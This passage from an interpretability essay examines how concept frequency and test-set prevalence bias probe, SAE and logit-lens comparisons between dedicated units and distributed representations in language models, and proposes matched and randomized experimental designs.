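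A low score for the linear map doesn't mean the model lacks the information. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and the linear map had a causality of 44%, but OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included a few examples.

Researchers could rotate the subject activations, rotate the map to match, and get the same results, so the high causality of common relations is not evidence of dedicated units. Someone who looked only at concepts with dedicated units could easily attribute to the units an advantage that common concepts have anyway. The size of that advantage is uncertain because Merullo and colleagues didn't vary frequency, their 24 relations differ in other ways, and their maps are not concept probes. They also leave open whether linear representations are more common for frequent concepts or just easier to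 find.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar bias. Researchers who trained SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet found that rarer concepts were less likely to have a feature of their own. The model could list every London borough, but the largest SAE, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of them. This makes sense because SAEs are trained to reduce average reconstruction error, and a feature for a rare concept hardly reduces it. A borough may therefore lack a feature because the SAE is too small, and the model's own activations may still represent the borough clearly.

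Suppose probes average 95% accuracy for concepts with a dedicated unit and 88% for concepts without one. If the concepts in the first group are a thousand times as common, frequency alone could account for the seven-point difference. But frequency might also improve decoding partly by causing the network to form dedicated units. We can't distinguish these explanations from the correlation alone. We would need to compare concepts of equal frequency, or run experiments in which researchers choose which concepts get a unit.

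### Prevalence in the test data

Prevalence causes a different problem, because it can change a probe's score when the network and the probe stay the same. Suppose a probe has a recall of 90%, meaning that it detects 90% of the texts about France, and a false positive rate of 5%. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. If $\pi$ is the prevalence,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}.$$

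The table adds three other measures. Average precision is the mean precision at the cut-offs that just include each positive example. For random scores, it roughly equals the prevalence. To calculate average precision and AUROC, I assume that scores for positive and negative texts follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| Prevalence | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" | AUROC | Average precision |
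|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 92.5% | 50% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 15% | 95.0% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 0.98 | 0.35 |

Accuracy is misleading when positives are rare, since a probe that never detects the concept can score higher than a useful one. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it can be used to compare concepts with different frequencies, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a user would get. Average precision reflects those false alarms, but it is only comparable between test sets with the same prevalence. If France has a dedicated unit and appears in 1% of its test examples, while Malta has no unit and appears in 0.1%, France will have much higher average precision even if the two probes have the same recall and false positive rate at every threshold.

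Prevalence can reverse the ranking of a unit and a distributed code. Suppose a France neuron fires at a fixed level on 90% of texts about France and on only 0.1% of other texts. Its AUROC is 0.95, lower than that of the probe in the table, because it can't rank the texts on which it doesn't fire. With balanced classes, its average precision is also lower, at 0.95 against the probe's 0.98. But at a prevalence of 1%, its average precision is higher, at 0.81 against 0.65, because it produces so few false alarms. Which result matters depends on how someone plans to use the detector.

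Rare positives also make the estimates imprecise. A sample of 10,000 tokens at a prevalence of 0.1% contains about ten positives, so the standard error of a 90% recall is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{10}}\approx 9.5\text{ percentage points}.$$

Reducing the uncertainty in recall to one percentage point takes about 900 positives, or 900,000 tokens at a prevalence of one in 1,000. It takes more if several positives come from the same text. The 9,990 negatives in the small sample don't make the recall estimate more precise.

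### Prevalence in the training data

A probe also needs positives to learn from, and a shortage of them hurts some probes more than others. In the simulated layer with 4,096 units, 1,000 balanced examples give a mean-difference probe 500 texts for each class average. At a prevalence of 1%, the positive average comes from only ten, and its noise dominates the probe's weights. If there are $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, the probe is about as good as one with

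$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{4}{1/n_+ + 1/n_-}$$

balanced examples. For ten positives and 990 negatives, that is about 40.

When positive examples are scarce, the mean-difference probe's accuracy on a balanced test set drops from 92% to about 65%, even with a well-placed cut-off. If France has its own unit, the best-single-unit probe still finds that unit almost every time and reaches 97.7%. The gap between the two probes grows from about 6 points to 33, although the network hasn't changed. Someone who used the single-unit probe for concepts with units and the mean-difference probe for the others could mistake the effect of scarce positives for a large benefit of having a unit.

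A logistic regression's offset also depends on how common the concept is in the training data. If a probe is trained on balanced data and then applied to texts with a prevalence of 1%, its offset should be lowered by $\log 99$, or about 4.6. Without that correction, the probe will predict the concept too often. The correction doesn't change AUROC or average precision, since they depend only on the ranking.

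Published tests give limited guidance on rare concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain from SAE probes at any prevalence between 5% and 95%, but many concepts of interest have a prevalence well below 5% in ordinary text.

### The head start of common words

Logit readings don't need positives for fitting, but they depend on how common the concept's word is. Let $f_t$ be the share of training tokens that are token $t$. By Bayes' rule, the ideal probability of $t$ after a context $x$ satisfies

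$$\log p(t\mid x)=\log f_t+\log\frac{p(x\mid t)}{p(x)}.$$

The first term on the right is the same in every context and is larger for common words. The second term measures how much more likely $t$ is in this context than in general. Training pushes a model's logits towards this sum, plus an offset that is the same for every token.

Suppose "France" makes up one token in 10,000 and "Malta" one in a million. The baseline logit for "France" is then higher by $\log 100$, or about 4.6. If one context makes "France" 1,000 times as likely as usual and another does the same for "Malta", "France" reaches a probability of 10% and "Malta" only 0.1%. The model has responded equally strongly to both contexts, but "France" would rank much higher among the logits. If France also has a dedicated unit, a researcher might attribute the higher rank to the unit rather than to the word's frequency.

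Comparing texts about France with other texts removes the head start. If the training that created the France unit also doubled how often the word "France" appeared, the word's logit could rise by $\log 2$, or about 0.7, on every text, and the comparison removes that increase too.

The comparison doesn't help if the output row of a rare word is a poor match for its concept. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, examined the vectors for individual words at 339 checkpoints of two language models, dividing the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency. Only the vectors of the top 100 words lost all trace of their random starting positions, while those of the less common groups kept some trace even after training. All these words are fairly common, so the vectors of rare words might keep more.

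Those results are mainly for input word vectors, and Papadimitriou and Prince didn't measure logits. If the output rows behave similarly, a logit lens would be less accurate for rare words even when a probe can decode the concept well. Papadimitriou and Prince also note that the most common words are often function words such as "the", so they can't separate the effects of frequency and grammatical role.

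### Rare words in matched sentences

In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) measured how much frequency affects output scores when the grammatical contrast stays the same. They started from a benchmark of 67 types of sentence pair, in which one sentence is acceptable and the other has a small grammatical error. For each type, they generated 1,000 pairs with common nouns, verbs and adjectives, 1,000 with rare ones and 1,000 with very rare ones. The very rare words occur less than about once in six million words of ordinary English.

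In seven language models without instruction training, the average log-probability per word was 2.58 lower for the least common words than for the most common. But in pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, the models gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points less often for very rare words than for common ones. A rare word lowers the probability of both sentences, so most of its effect cancels when researchers compare them.

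Some drops were much larger than the small overall average. For one type of passive sentence, the average across six of the models fell by 14.1 points. In one pair with very rare words, the model had to prefer "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" to the same sentence with "lolled", which requires knowing that "lug" can take an object and "loll" normally can't. Contrasts that depend on visible word endings, such as singular and plural agreement, were much less affected and sometimes improved. Rarity therefore hurts most when a task requires knowledge about a particular word, as reading a concept such as Malta probably does.

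The size of the drop also depended on the readout. On sentences that omit a verb's object, accuracy fell by 1.6 points when the researchers compared the sentences' probabilities, and by 14.4 points when they asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "yes". Part of the reason is that accuracy with common words was already about 20 points lower with the first method, which left less room for a drop.

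White and Arase also found that rare words made the test less reliable. On sentence types where the models got worse, three English speakers chose the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones, excluding pairs they couldn't decide. Keeping only the pairs that at least two people supported reduced the models' drop from 6.7 points to 4.2. So some of a model's apparent weakness on rare concepts may come from unreliable labels.

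### When a frequent phrase lowers a probe's score

Higher frequency doesn't always raise a probe's score. In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) trained logistic regression probes to distinguish the preposition "up" from other words in the same sentences. They then applied the probes to "up" in phrases such as "pick up". The "logit" they report is the probe's score $w\cdot x+b$, not the language model's output logit.

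In the last layer of OLMo-3 7B, the score averaged 8.25 over about 4,000 phrases. It fell by 1.00 for each standard deviation increase in log-frequency and by 2.72 for each standard deviation increase in predictability, which measures how often "up" follows the verb. Higher frequency also lowered the score in three smaller models that Houghton and colleagues trained.

They conclude that models store common phrases as wholes. A model would then represent the phrase instead of its parts, though not necessarily with a dedicated unit. Another explanation is that "up" has less of its usual meaning in common phrases such as "give up". To test this, they added examples of "up" inside words such as "cup" to the probe's training data. The effect of frequency remained, but predictability had no effect in one of the small models and raised the score in another. The preposition still made up half of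 the positive training examples, so I don't think this test rules out an effect of meaning.

"Up" can also remain easy to decode even as its score falls. For a phrase one standard deviation above average in both frequency and predictability, the expected score is about 4.5, which corresponds to a probability of 99%, so almost all such examples would still be classified correctly. A researcher could therefore find a large effect by comparing average scores but hardly any by comparing accuracies.

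### Separating frequency from the unit

Researchers working with an existing network can match each concept that has a dedicated unit with a concept of similar training frequency that has none. This requires access to the training data and a way to count concepts in it. Merullo and colleagues needed about a day on 900 processors to search roughly two trillion tokens for 10,000 terms. Word counts also only approximate a concept's frequency, since a text can be about France without naming it. General estimates of word frequency, which White and Arase used, are easier to obtain but may not reflect a particular model's data.

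Matching also excludes some concepts. If concepts with dedicated units occur between 10,000 and 10 million times, and concepts without them occur between 100 and 100,000 times, only concepts that occur between 10,000 and 100,000 times can be matched. The result then applies only to that range. The matched concepts may still differ in importance, which in the toy models also helped determine which concepts got a neuron.

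Reporting results by frequency band keeps more of the concepts and can reveal an effect that exists only among rare ones. But if 60 concepts are split evenly into three bands, each band has only 20, and the standard error of its average is about 1.7 times that of the overall average. If every concept in a band has a dedicated unit, or none does, the unit's effect can't be estimated within that band because there is nothing to compare.

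Prevalence is easier to control. Researchers can train and test every concept with the same numbers of positives and negatives, then use the precision formula to calculate precision at a realistic prevalence. The main difficulty is finding enough positives for rare concepts. Keyword searches and generated texts make this easier but may cover only the most obvious examples. A test also needs many negatives if false positives matter, since at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 negatives will produce only about ten.

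The most convincing remedy is to decide at random which concepts get units. Researchers could choose 100 concepts, sort them into frequency bands, and randomly assign units to half the concepts in each band. A second network, trained the same way, would have units for the other half. Each concept would then have a unit in only one of the networks, and frequency could not determine which concepts got them. Both networks would need the same labels and extra training for all 100 concepts, including those without units.

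This means training new networks, with several pairs to average out differences between runs. Units may also fail to form for rare concepts, because the network sees too few examples. Dropping those concepts would bring the bias back, so the analysis should keep every concept in its assigned group. Units can also affect other concepts. When Cloud and colleagues reserved a unit for "California", it also became associated with Oregon and Texas. A third network without reserved units would help show whether units reserved for related concepts had made the unassigned ones easier or harder to decode.

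Random assignment measures the effect of units that researchers impose, which may differ from the effect of units that form naturally. A common concept may already have a direction with almost no interference, so reserving a unit for it might change little. A rare concept could gain more, but the toy models suggest that reserving a unit for it would leave less capacity for concepts that the network uses more often. Researchers should therefore report results for both the assigned and unassigned concepts in each frequency band.
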